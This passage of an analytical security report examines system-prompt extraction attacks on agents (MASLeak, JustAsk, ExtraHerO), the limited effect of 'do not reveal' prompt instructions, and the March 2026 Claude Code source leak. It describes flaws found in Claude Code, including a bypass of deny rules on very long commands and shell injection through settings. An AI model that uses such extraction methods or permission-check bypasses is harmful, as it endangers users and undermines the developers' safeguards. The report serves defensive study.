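If each of the three probabilities were 90%, the attack would succeed 73% of the time. MASLeak raises the first and third by getting each agent to pass on the request along with everything collected so far, as a computer worm spreads. Wang and colleagues tested it on 810 synthetic systems of three to six agents, and it typically needed fewer than ten queries per system. The table shows average scores, on a scale of 0 to 1, for two of the four models.

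| What the attack recovered | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts, by similarity | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| System prompts, by exact match | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tools | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Number of agents | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Connections between agents | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The number of agents and their connections were easiest to recover, and tools were hard to recover. The paper's headline figure of 87% for prompts and task instructions matches the average similarity for GPT-4o, the most vulnerable of the four models, not the share of prompts recovered intact. MASLeak repeats its queries and keeps what the answers have in common to filter out invented details. When it recovered a tool, it named the right one at least 93% of the time. But it matched each answer to the closest entry in a prepared list of tools, which a real attacker may not have.

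Wang and colleagues also report overall scores of 79.2% on applications built with the CrewAI framework and 81.4% on applications on the Coze hosting platform. Both scores are averages of seven measures, including the two easy ones. The researchers ran ten public CrewAI examples on their own machines, and recruited PhD students designed the ten Coze applications. The attack therefore works on real platforms, but it was not tested on anyone's confidential product. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

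Builders can use the three probabilities to see where they might intervene. A scaffold that passes only defined fields between agents, such as a date or a file name, makes it harder for a request to travel and for a stolen prompt to return. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in single agents, where extraction was less successful when the scaffold showed the user only the final answer, without the model's reasoning and tool calls.

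### How much a "do not reveal" instruction helps

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt telling the agent to keep its instructions confidential. Three studies measured its effect, and their results seem to conflict.

| Attack | Defence in the prompt | Measure | Without | With | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustAsk | One sentence | Similarity | 0.719 | 0.676 | 6.0% |
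| JustAsk | List of known attack types | Similarity | 0.719 | 0.587 | 18.4% |
| MASLeak | Instruction to refuse | Average of seven measures | 0.743 | 0.704 | 5.2% |
| ExtraHerO | Instruction to ignore such requests | Similarity | 0.814 | 0.726 | 10.8% |
| ExtraHerO | Same instruction | Keyword recall | 0.499 | 0.146 | 70.7% |

The last two rows describe the same attack and the same defence. The defensive instruction hardly changes the similarity score but removes most of the attacker's gain in keyword recall. This can happen if the agent still describes its general purpose but stops giving names and rules. Builders usually want to protect names and rules, so the keyword recall figure is more informative here. However, it probably overstates how well the defence would work against a determined attacker, because Li and colleagues did not adapt any attack to the defence.

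The JustAsk figures may understate the defences' effect for a similar reason. Zheng and colleagues built the test prompts from what the same models had disclosed in the earlier experiment, so a model that merely described itself in its usual way would partly match the "true" prompt without revealing it. If that alone produced a similarity of 0.5, the one-sentence defence would have removed about 20% of the real disclosure and the longer one about 60%. The paper doesn't report this baseline similarity, so these percentages only illustrate how much the results depend on it.

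The longer defence, about 2,500 characters, lists the kinds of question JustAsk uses and supplies a standard refusal. It should therefore do well against JustAsk, but an attacker using an approach that is not on the list might get further. The short version did not help every model. For Claude Opus 4.5, similarity rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616.

A confidentiality instruction takes only one line, so it is still worth including if disclosure would be a nuisance, but it can't be relied on to prevent disclosure. Zheng and colleagues advise defenders to treat system prompts as effectively public. Their 100% figure is weak support for that advice, but the Claude Code case supports it well, and any prompt that ships inside an installed program is readable. Passwords and access keys should stay out of prompts.

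### What conversation cannot reveal

A classifier on the provider's server runs outside the agent's context. The agent may see that the classifier blocked a call, and in Claude Code's auto mode it also receives a reason, but it can't access the classifier's weights or thresholds. If someone asks how the classifier works, the agent can only repeat the messages it has received or guess. Testers should check what an outsider could learn from those messages, since very detailed reasons for refusals gradually expose the rules behind them.

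Enforcement code is also absent from the context, so an outsider with a perfect copy of the prompt still cannot tell which rules the scaffold enforces. The missing check in OpenCode's edit tool is an example. The code stays hidden only if the agent's tools cannot read the files that contain it. Manus's tools could read such files, but the code they exposed only received commands.

Users can also learn about an agent's hidden skills from its work, without asking it anything. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) tested SigLeak, a method that infers a hidden skill from an agent's visible steps and writes a substitute. Agents with the substitute succeeded on 6.88 percentage points more tasks, on average, than agents with no skill. Two simpler methods gained 3.25 and 3.74 points, so roughly half of the benefit did not require SigLeak. These gains measure how useful the substitute is, not how closely it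 resembles the original text. A builder who wants to protect a skill therefore has to test what users can infer from the agent's visible commands and results, even if the agent refuses every question about its instructions.

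## Judging what attackers gain: the Claude Code leak of March 2026

Questioning an agent does not expose the code that enforces its rules, but on 31 March 2026 Anthropic published this code for Claude Code by mistake. Attackers gained readable source for a program that runs commands on developers' machines, though they could already study the copy that every user installs. The leak therefore helped them only as far as the readable source is more useful than the installed copy.

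### The release and the reactions

That day Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, the package contained a 59.8 MB source map that exposed about 512,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Bun, which Anthropic uses to build the program, produces source maps by default, and Anthropic's list of files to exclude from the package did not cover them.

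The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and posted about it on X, drawing millions of views. Trend Micro describes the source as embedded in the map, while InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* describes a link from the map to a publicly accessible archive in Anthropic's own cloud storage. Within hours, people had copied the code to many GitHub repositories. Anthropic withdrew the version and demanded that copies be removed, but too late to stop them from spreading.

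Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Roy Paz of the security company LayerX, who thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards failed to catch a source map.

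Anthropic had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code and how it connected to the company's internal systems. InfoQ counts the March 2026 leak as the third such error, while other coverage counts it as the second. A few days before the March leak, Anthropic had also left close to 3,000 internal files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model.

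On 2 April Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* reports that he asked about Claude's capabilities, the risk of malicious use and the company's exposure to further attacks. He also asked why Anthropic had rolled back some of its internal safety protocols. He wrote that Claude was critical to national security operations and that "if it is replicated, we sacrifice the competitive edge". The leak alone did not make it possible to replicate Claude, because it did not include the model's weights. His questions about further attacks are more relevant to the leak.

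### What outsiders could already read

Much of the leaked material was already on users' machines in compressed form. Before release, a build tool removes comments from the original code and replaces meaningful names with short ones. The compressed code runs the same way but is much harder for a person to follow.

| Material | In the leak | Available to outsiders before |
|---|---|---|
| Original code with names, comments and file layout | Yes | Only for early versions from 2025 |
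| System prompts and tool descriptions | Yes | Yes, as plain text in the program |
| Permission checks | Yes | Yes, in compressed code |
| The program's requests to Anthropic's servers | Yes | Yes, by logging the traffic |
| Software that runs on those servers | No | No |
| Model weights and training data | No | No |
| Customer data and credentials | No, according to Anthropic | No |

The source also revealed unreleased features and internal model names, which interest competitors more than attackers. About 40 tools had their own permission checks, and InfoQ reports that the component that handles model calls has about 46,000 lines. Paz was more concerned about what the code might reveal about Anthropic's internal interfaces and processes, which could help sophisticated attackers look for ways around its safeguards. But the client code does not show how the server produces its answers.

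The first row of the table is therefore the main gain for an attacker. Comments can be especially useful because they record what a developer assumed about normal use, and an attacker looks for cases where those assumptions fail.

### Flaws found before the leak

Researchers had been finding serious flaws in Claude Code for months before they had the leaked source code. The table shows the version that fixed each flaw, taken from stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code*, a list of the product's CVE records. Each CVE number publicly identifies one known security flaw.

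| CVE number | General effect | Made public | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54794 | Access to files outside the project | August 2025 | 0.2.111 |
| CVE-2025-54795 | Commands ran without the user's approval | August 2025 | 1.0.20 |
| CVE-2025-55284 | File contents could leave the machine without approval | August 2025 | 1.0.4 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Project code ran before the user had trusted the folder | October 2025 | 1.0.111 |
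| CVE-2025-64755 | The agent could write files anywhere on the machine | November 2025 | 2.0.31 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Anthropic access keys could leak before the user had trusted the folder | January 2026 | 2.0.65 |

*An Evening with Claude (Code)* (Chester, 2025) describes how an outsider examined Claude Code. Adam Chester, who tests security for the company SpecterOps, expected the program to be open source but found a single file of heavily obfuscated code and a check meant to stop people from examining the program as it ran. He got past both, found the function that determines whether a shell command needs approval, and called it directly. This let him test many commands without waiting for the model to propose each one.

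That function relied on long lists of text patterns. The patterns for a common text-editing command missed some forms of the command that write to files, so a successful prompt injection could have written to any location on the user's machine and used that access to run code. Chester found the flaw in one evening. Anthropic acknowledged his report on 28 October 2025 and released the fix on 31 October. He published his account three weeks later, when most users already had the new version.

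Chester also logged the program's traffic and saw that a second model screened some commands. The request contained that model's full instructions, including a list of examples it should treat as attacks. An outsider could therefore read the safety check's prompt without seeing the source code.

The other records give less detail about how the flaws were found. GCVE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) lists the means of discovery as unknown. Chester credits Elad Beber with a detailed account of CVE-2025-54795 and the protections around it, which later helped Chester recognise one of the patterns. Check Point Research published its findings on CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 in early 2026, after Anthropic had fixed every issue the firm reported.

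Some people already had readable source when these cases occurred, because copies from early 2025 were still circulating. Chester looked up an article about one of these copies and found it a useful starting point. But by October the copy was about eight months old, and the program had changed so much that he had to start again with the current package, so the old source saved him little work.

### Flaws found in the leaked source

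On 2 April, Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) reported that Claude Code did not enforce users' deny rules on very long commands. Adversa AI added on 4 April that Anthropic had apparently fixed this in version 2.1.90.

The patch date is less certain than that update suggests. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 2.1.90 to 1 April, the day before Adversa published. The full release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, mention a weakness in deny rules, which Adversa took to be the one it had found. But that note concerns the tool for PowerShell, the Windows command language, and Adversa had tested the tool for Bash, the usual shell on Linux and older Macs. None of Anthropic's notes from 1 to 18 April mentions very long Bash commands. An organisation that relies on deny rules should therefore test its own version with a harmless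 command instead of trusting either date.

Anthropic already had part of a fix. The leaked source contained a newer program for analysing commands, which checked the deny rules in the right order, but Anthropic had not enabled it in public releases. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* repeats this finding from press coverage of Adversa's work, so it is not a second confirmation. The existence of a correct check does not mean that Anthropic withheld a finished patch. The company may still have been testing the newer program, and Adversa's report does not show that Anthropic's engineers knew the older code was unsafe.

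Adversa's explanation of the cause is also weaker than its evidence for the flaw. It argues that Anthropic dropped the checks because they used too many tokens. But the internal ticket it cites concerns a frozen screen, and Adversa's own proposed solution describes checking deny rules as text matching that takes little computation. That solution is sound. It checks the whole command against the deny rules first and limits only the slower analysis. A stricter option is to refuse any command that the scaffold cannot fully analyse.

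The flaw turned a refusal into a request for the user's approval, so in an interactive session the user could still say no. This is a weak safeguard when users approve nearly every prompt, and it may be absent in automated runs. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* quotes Adversa's finding that Claude itself also refused some obviously malicious commands during the tests.

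Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes a faster search. The company began analysing the source on the evening of the leak, using Claude and Codex models to help sort the results. Automated analysis produced more than 100 possible problems, which the team narrowed to eight hypotheses and then to three flaws it could demonstrate. Phoenix Security sent Anthropic the first report at 21:13 UTC on 31 March.

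In all three flaws, Claude Code passed outside text, such as a setting or a file name, to the operating system's shell without making sure that the shell would treat it only as data. In the worst case, an attacker could steal passwords from an automated build system. The code involved starts an editor, looks up programs and handles logins. It runs outside the agent loop, so the permission rules and sandbox, which protect the model's tool calls, offered no protection. Anyone who lists a scaffold's controls should include such supporting code, because an audit of tools alone would miss it.

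Anthropic disputed that these were flaws, saying that the login helper worked as designed and that an attacker who can change the relevant environment variable can already run code. On 3 April it closed two of the reports as merely informative. Phoenix objected that automated systems often load settings from a stranger's proposed change without the usual trust prompt. Both positions have some force. An attacker may need access that is already dangerous to exploit a developer's own machine, but may only need to submit a file to exploit a build server that processes outside contributions. Such a server should take its settings from a trusted source, whatever Anthropic changes in the program.

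Anthropic's release notes suggest that it acted on part of this. On 10 April it fixed a flaw of the same kind in code that looks up programs, and on 15 April it added protection against malicious file names when opening files in an editor. Both entries closely resemble Phoenix's findings, although Anthropic did not credit the company in either. The official records had appeared on 6 April, so if these were the fixes, the two flaws were public for four and nine days before users could install the fixes. Chester's flaw stayed private until after it was fixed.

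Some reports combine separate flaws under one CVE number. BeyondMachines places all three of Phoenix's findings under CVE-2026-35022, but that number concerns only the login helpers. CVE-2026-35020 concerns the lookup of programs, and CVE-2026-35021 concerns the editor. GCVE's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026) is labelled "disputed" and names the security company VulnCheck, not Anthropic, as the body that assigned the number. None of the three numbers refers to Adversa's finding, and Anthropic's list of advisories to July 2026 has no entry for it.

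Another flaw is easy to confuse with these because it involves the same version. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* describes a weakness in how the sandbox checked the addresses it allowed. Anthropic said it had found the problem itself, and it published the fix on 27 March. The leaked version, 2.1.88, contained the fix.

### Advisory counts before and after

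If the leak had made flaws much easier to find, the number of published advisories might have risen. The site goard, which displays information from GitHub, lists 30 advisories that Anthropic published for Claude Code by 21 July 2026. One is undated, but its position in the list places it in 2025.

| Period | Advisories | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 to 30 March 2026 | 22 | 2.4 |
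| 31 March to 21 July 2026 | 8 | 2.2 |

The rate hardly changed, and most of the later advisories cannot have resulted from the leak. Anthropic had fixed three of the eight flaws in versions before 2.1.88, so someone had found them before the source became public. Two others affect Claude Desktop, a separate program. The leaked code could have helped people find the remaining three, but the list does not show how they were found.

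At least one of the three flaws was definitely present in the leaked version. vuln.today reports that CVE-2026-55607, which let a malicious repository escape the sandbox on a Mac, affected versions 2.1.38 to 2.1.162. An old copy can keep some value for attackers when flaws like this go unfixed. Anthropic released 17 versions between 1 and 18 April alone, but this flaw remained until June, and anyone who had found it in the March source could have used it until then.

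Several things limit the comparison:

- Advisories can appear long after a repair. Version 1.0.111 fixed one flaw that Anthropic announced on 3 October 2025 and another that it announced on 3 February 2026. A flaw found in April 2026 might not have had an advisory by July.
- Anthropic's list leaves out flaws that it disputes. Phoenix's three would raise the later total from 8 to 11, or about three a month.
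- Many repairs never get an advisory. The release notes for 8 to 17 April include more than a dozen fixes to permissions and related checks, four of them to deny rules. Without a similar count for earlier months, it is impossible to say whether this was unusual.

The delay does not seem to explain everything. At the start of October, the latest record in the CVE list *claude-code* was still dated 29 June 2026. Either Anthropic had published no records in the three months since, or the list had fallen behind.

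The greater difficulty is that AI changed the search for flaws everywhere at about the same time. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and Anthropic and OpenAI began using their models to secure important software. Epoch AI found that 21 large software organisations together reported more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before the announcement. Epoch attributes the increase partly to flaws being easier to find and possibly also to greater interest in looking for them.

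A rise in Claude Code's advisories after March would therefore have been weak evidence that the leak was responsible, because rises were common in products that had leaked nothing. The flat rate is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's own models may have found and removed flaws before outsiders could report them, or researchers may have turned to other software. The counts rule out a large increase in published flaws by July, but they are not enough to determine whether the leak led to five more discoveries or none.

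They also don't show how often criminals used any of these flaws. In June 2026, *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* listed no Claude Code flaws as being in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Three had publicly available attack code. The catalogue includes only flaws that CISA has evidence were used in real attacks, so it could easily omit flaws used in quiet thefts from individual developers. Still, there was no public sign of widespread exploitation in the first three months after the leak.

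### How AI changes the value of hidden code

Compressing a program's code protects it by slowing down each attacker. Chester's work suggests that a skilled person in 2025 needed roughly one evening to find one usable flaw. Chester spent much of that evening working out what mangled functions did and trying possible commands. Language models can help with both, so the delay is probably shorter now.

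Phoenix's team, using AI tools and the readable source, went from the first analysis to a report in a few hours. Phoenix did not try the same search on the compressed package, so this result doesn't measure how much time the original names and comments saved. A comparison with Chester's result also can't measure it, because the two looked for different kinds of flaw and had different skills. Epoch's figures don't settle the question either. Software companies usually search their own products with access to the source, so a large increase in the flaws they find is weak evidence of how well AI reads someone else's compressed code.

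As models get better at reading compressed code, a leak of the original may give attackers less that they could not have learned anyway. It may also become more urgent for the developer, because attackers can turn any remaining advantage into a working attack within hours. The urgency probably matters more in the first days after a leak, while the reduced advantage to attackers probably matters more over a year of frequent releases and steadily better models.

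Developers can also use AI to run the same search before release. Phoenix started with no inside knowledge and had a report ready on the first evening, so a company whose own engineers can interpret the results could reasonably do the same for each major version. The company can also measure how much protection it gets from hiding names and comments by giving one model the original source and another the packaged program, in the same kind of paired test as for prompt injection.

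On 17 April, Anthropic switched Claude Code from bundled JavaScript to a native binary, a program in the processor's machine code. Anthropic gave no reason in the release notes. A native binary is usually harder to study than compressed JavaScript, but it still runs on the user's computer, and users can log what it sends.

### Malware that needed only the news

The clearest harm to the public came from malware disguised as the leaked source, and it did not depend on any flaw in Claude Code. By 1 April, within 24 hours of the leak, criminals were offering these fake copies on GitHub and promising extras such as unlocked business features. Trend Micro reports that some of the pages appeared near the top of Google's results for people who searched for the code.

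The malware had two parts. Vidar steals browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and session tokens, which can let a thief into an account without its password. GhostSocks routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's machine, so their criminal activity seems to come from it. A developer who wanted to read about Claude Code's permission checks could lose access to every service open in the browser, even if they didn't have Claude Code installed.

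Trend Micro scanned 104 repositories that used related keywords and were created within seven days of the leak. It confirmed that two of them, about 2%, distributed malware. That percentage doesn't measure a searcher's risk of becoming a victim, because a malicious page near the top of the search results can attract more visitors than a hundred harmless copies. The report gives no number of victims. Accounts that GitHub removed before the scan would also be missing from the total.

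The criminals' campaign had been running since at least February 2026 and had imitated more than 25 software brands, including other AI tools, trading programs and video editors. They did not need the source, and without the leak they would have used another popular name. Anthropic's mistake gave them a subject that many developers were suddenly searching for, so the additional harm is the number of people who fell for this lure but would not have fallen for another. That number is unknown, but this is the only part of the damage for which there is direct evidence of criminals using the leak.

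Users can protect themselves by installing developer tools only through the maker's own channels and treating any offer of leaked software as hostile. Companies can enforce the first precaution by allowing only approved sources on work machines.

In an unrelated attack on the day of the leak, 31 March, npm carried malicious versions of axios, a widely used library that Claude Code depends on, for about three hours. InfoQ warns that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code during that time may have received a program that gives an attacker remote control. Affected developers needed to check which version of axios they had. This attack doesn't count as harm from the leak, because it would have happened anyway.

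### A blueprint, or code that was already readable

People who studied the leak disagreed about how much it helped attackers. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that attackers can get past the defences against prompt injection more easily if they know where those defences are, and that they don't have to guess at suitable wording if they know the system prompt. Another replied that anyone who really wanted the code already had it, since the prompts were in plain text and the rest was available in compressed form.

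Both commenters are right, but about different parts of the scaffold. As the second commenter says, the prompts gave an attacker almost nothing new. For permission checks, however, that commenter underrates the difference between code that a specialist can decipher and code that thousands of people can read at once. Adversa's report quotes a developer's comment about how long normal commands would be, and compression would have removed that comment. A patient tester might have found the flaw anyway by trying unusual commands, but the comment showed which assumption to test.

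In SecurityWeek, Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium calls the leak "an operational blueprint" that shows how Claude Code handles input and enforces permissions, but says it is no foolproof roadmap to exploitation. Her view fits the record so far. Researchers found real weaknesses within days, some of them disputed, and none had led to a known wave of attacks. Adversa, Phoenix and Trend Micro sell security services and have some interest in making the danger look large, so the effects they demonstrated deserve more weight than the titles and severity scores in their reports.

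There is less evidence about prompt injection. Knowing how the MELON defence worked helped attackers, but MELON relied on a secret. Claude Code's permission rules do not depend on one in the same way, and the leak did not include its server-side classifier. The August test of auto mode did not compare attackers who had the source with attackers who didn't, so it can't show what difference the leak made.

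More readers also meant more people reporting problems. If Anthropic's April fixes did come from Phoenix's work, users are now safer from those two flaws than they would have been without the leak. This benefit depends on how quickly the developer responds, because attackers have the same information as the researchers between publication and repair. Users who do not update remain exposed for longer.

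It is therefore safest for builders to assume that an attacker has read every line that runs on the user's machine, including the comments. Deny rules can work under that assumption if the scaffold checks every command, whatever its length. In the case Adversa reported, a sandbox without network access would have provided a second barrier.

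## Judging what competitors gain from an exposed scaffold

Competitors search an exposed scaffold for things that work, rather than for the mistakes an attacker would look for. A competitor's gain is the difference between that scaffold and the one it would otherwise have had. This difference can be small even if the scaffold is excellent, because competitors can also read open-source agents and public documentation and test their own designs.

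### Separating the scaffold from the model

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Testers can separate their effects by running several models in each of several scaffolds, with the same tasks and limits. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with three models and three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold has no context compaction, retries or checks. The improved one shortens the context, simplifies the tool descriptions and retries failed calls. The full one adds self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to earlier states. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of 50 steps. The scores, from spring 2026, are the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

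| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For GPT-5.4, the calculation is:

```
mean     = (55.0 + 58.5 + 63.5) / 3 = 59.0
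variance = (4.0² + 0.5² + 4.5²) / 3 = 12.17
```

The average variance is 18.48 across scaffolds and 2.37 across models, a ratio of 7.8. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

The best model also depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 led in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, and the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one successful attempt in 200, so they could easily be due to chance.

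The ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on which models are tested. Zhang and colleagues chose these three because they were close together on a public leaderboard, which keeps the variance across models small. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every scaffold, the variance across scaffolds would be the same, but the variance across models would rise to about 104, more than five times as large. Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability. Within those limits, their result supports the demand that evaluators disclose the scaffold behind a score.

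Other comparisons put the two contributions closer together. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, a benchmark that held the prompt, budget and evaluator fixed. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a second comparison from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues collected the figures for SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

| Comparison | Range from changing the scaffold | Range from changing the model |
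|---|---|---|
| Claw-SWE-Bench | 27.4 points | 29.4 points |
| SWE-bench Verified leaderboard | 19.4 points | 22.8 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, leading models | 9.5 points | 4.9 points |

A range depends only on the best and worst entries, so one poor scaffold can make scaffolds in general look very important. A competitor with a working product already has a reasonable scaffold and needs to know how much the exposed one would add to it.

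### How close a small scaffold comes

Mini-SWE-agent is a useful baseline because any competitor can download it. It has roughly 100 lines of code and a single shell tool. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists its scores on SWE-bench Verified beside those that model companies reported with their own scaffolds. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of the tasks and the company's scaffold solved 63.7%. With Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, the scores were 74.2% and 76.2%, so the gap had narrowed from 10.9 points to 2.

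Hu and colleagues found the same trend in other scaffolds. OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own experiment, they compared mini-SWE-agent with the much larger OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead shrank from 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.67 with the strongest. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode scored 34.3% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%, a difference of about two tasks.

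The pattern reversed on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, an agent must recreate a whole program by studying how a finished copy behaves. OpenCode consistently helped the strongest models on this benchmark but gave weaker ones no comparable advantage. Repairing a known bug usually means changing a few functions, and companies may have trained their models on similar tasks. An agent building a program from scratch has many more ways to waste steps, and a better scaffold helps only if the model can use it.

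Hu and colleagues also tested how much of a commercial scaffold's advantage an outsider could reproduce. They started from mini-SWE-agent and added simple versions of five components they identified in products such as Claude Code and Codex: file tools, compaction, a task list, sub-agents, and skills loaded on demand. They called the result NanoHarness and ran it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The scores date from September 2026.

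| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | NanoHarness | Mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.76 | 52.48 | 51.35 | 45.14 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52.33 | 51.68 | 50.25 | 42.88 |

NanoHarness recovered 78% of Claude Code's lead over mini-SWE-agent with one model and 81% with the other. OpenCode, which is open source, came within 0.7 points of Claude Code with both models. A competitor that already had a scaffold as good as OpenCode would therefore have gained less than a point on this test by copying Claude Code exactly.

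That estimate may be too low for a company whose agent runs on Claude, since Anthropic builds Claude Code around its own models. In the SWE-bench Pro figures that Zhang and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard research scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. But most of Anthropic's direct competitors sell their own models, and Zhang and colleagues cite a scaffold that was tuned for one model and scored lower with another.

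Benchmarks also leave out much of what a product needs, such as safety and a good user experience. A competitor could save engineering time by studying how Anthropic solved those problems, and benchmarks don't measure that saving.

### When the two bodies of evidence conflict

The results disagree partly because they compare different things. Zhang and colleagues compared similar models in very different scaffolds, while the mini-SWE-agent results cover models that were released many months apart and differ much more. The scaffold may therefore decide which of two close competitors looks better in a given month, while new models account for most of the progress over a year.

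Two studies still conflict, having found very different effects with the same model and benchmark. One of them, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had AI agents improve a scaffold automatically.

| GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 100 tasks | 55.0% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Lin and colleagues, all 500 tasks | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.4 points |

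Lin and colleagues' simple scaffold, which had only a shell tool, scored almost 12 points higher than Zhang and colleagues' full scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Mini-SWE-agent reached 78.2% with the same model. The task sets differ, so these scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the minimal scaffold in Zhang and colleagues' grid was a weak example of a simple design.

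The limit of 50 steps may also have mattered. In mini-SWE-agent, three of the five Qwen models that Hu and colleagues tested averaged more than 50 steps per task on SWE-bench Pro. If a tight limit cuts many runs short, a scaffold that avoids wasted steps gains a large advantage, some of which would disappear under a looser limit. Neither study tested this. The smaller figure is the better guide to what a competitor could gain, since a competitor would compare the exposed code with a competent scaffold.

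### Which parts carry the gain

Lin and colleagues began with a shell tool and a short system prompt. In each round, the agent attempted each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, twice. A second agent analysed the failures, and a third edited the scaffold and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. The next round tested those predictions, and the system could undo edits that had not worked. All three agents used GPT-5.4. Ten rounds took about 32 hours.

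The scaffold's score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex. Barbaste and colleagues mistakenly give Codex's 71.9% as the improved scaffold's score on SWE-bench Verified. All these scores date from April 2026.

The 7.3-point increase probably overstates the improvement. Lin and colleagues reported the best configuration from the ten rounds and scored it on the tasks that had guided the edits, so some of the increase may be luck or adaptation to those tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a cleaner test, and there the improved scaffold gained only 0.4 points, though it also used 12% fewer tokens. On the original 89 tasks, it raised the scores of models from three other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, so its design was not specific to GPT-5.4.

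Lin and colleagues also put each improved part into the original scaffold alone:

| Part added alone | Change in score | Equivalent in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | +5.6 points | 5 |
| Tools | +3.3 points | 3 |
| Middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) | +2.2 points | 2 |
| System prompt | −2.3 points | −2 |

Each difference amounts to only a few tasks, so the ranking of the parts is uncertain. The separate gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the full scaffold's 7.3, because several parts led the agent to repeat the same checks.

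The new system prompt had 79 lines of general working rules, some of which relied on the tools and middleware around them. A competitor who extracted only such a prompt would get instructions that its own scaffold might not support. Text can still be valuable, since the improved memory, which helped most, consisted of 12 written lessons about specific mistakes. A file of such lessons may deserve more protection than a long prompt about good habits.

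Tools also raised scores in Hu and colleagues' experiment, by 4.57 points with one model and 3.54 with the other. Task-specific sub-agents raised them more, by 5.91 and 4.46 points, but general-purpose sub-agents lowered them. Compaction also lowered scores, by 4.86 and 3.85 points, even though it cut the input by more than half. ProgramBench requires an agent to remember many small details, which a summary can lose.

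A competitor reading leaked source would see compaction, sub-agents and tools, but little evidence of which ones helped. The company that wrote the code may have test results that show this, but they are not part of the installed program. Copying everything is a poor substitute for knowing which parts help, because extra parts can make an agent worse. Zhang and colleagues cite a report by the software company Vercel, whose agent's success rate on its tasks rose from 80% to 100% after developers cut its tools from 15 to two.

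Automatic improvement makes copying even less attractive. If a competitor can produce a competitive scaffold for its own model with a few days of computing, it has little reason to take one designed for someone else's. However, *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) cites a study which found that automatic changes often make agents more reliable without consistently solving the hardest remaining tasks.

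### What competitors copied

Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of several scaffolds in April and July 2026 and concluded that the products had begun to imitate each other. Codex reused the names of hook events and could now import Claude Code's sessions and settings, and OpenHands could read Claude Code's plug-in format.

The leak came just before that period, so the dates alone can't rule it out as the source. The type of material copied is better evidence of whether it was.

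| What others adopted | Where they could find it without the leak |
|---|---|
| Names of hook events | Documentation for users who write hooks |
| Format of sessions and settings | Files on every user's machine |
| Plug-in format | Documentation and published plug-ins |

All three are interfaces that Anthropic had to reveal so that customers could use them. They are valuable to a competitor because they help it attract those customers. A team that has written dozens of hooks and kept months of session history has a reason to stay with Claude Code, but less of one if a competitor's tool can import them. OpenAI could have built such an importer without the leak.

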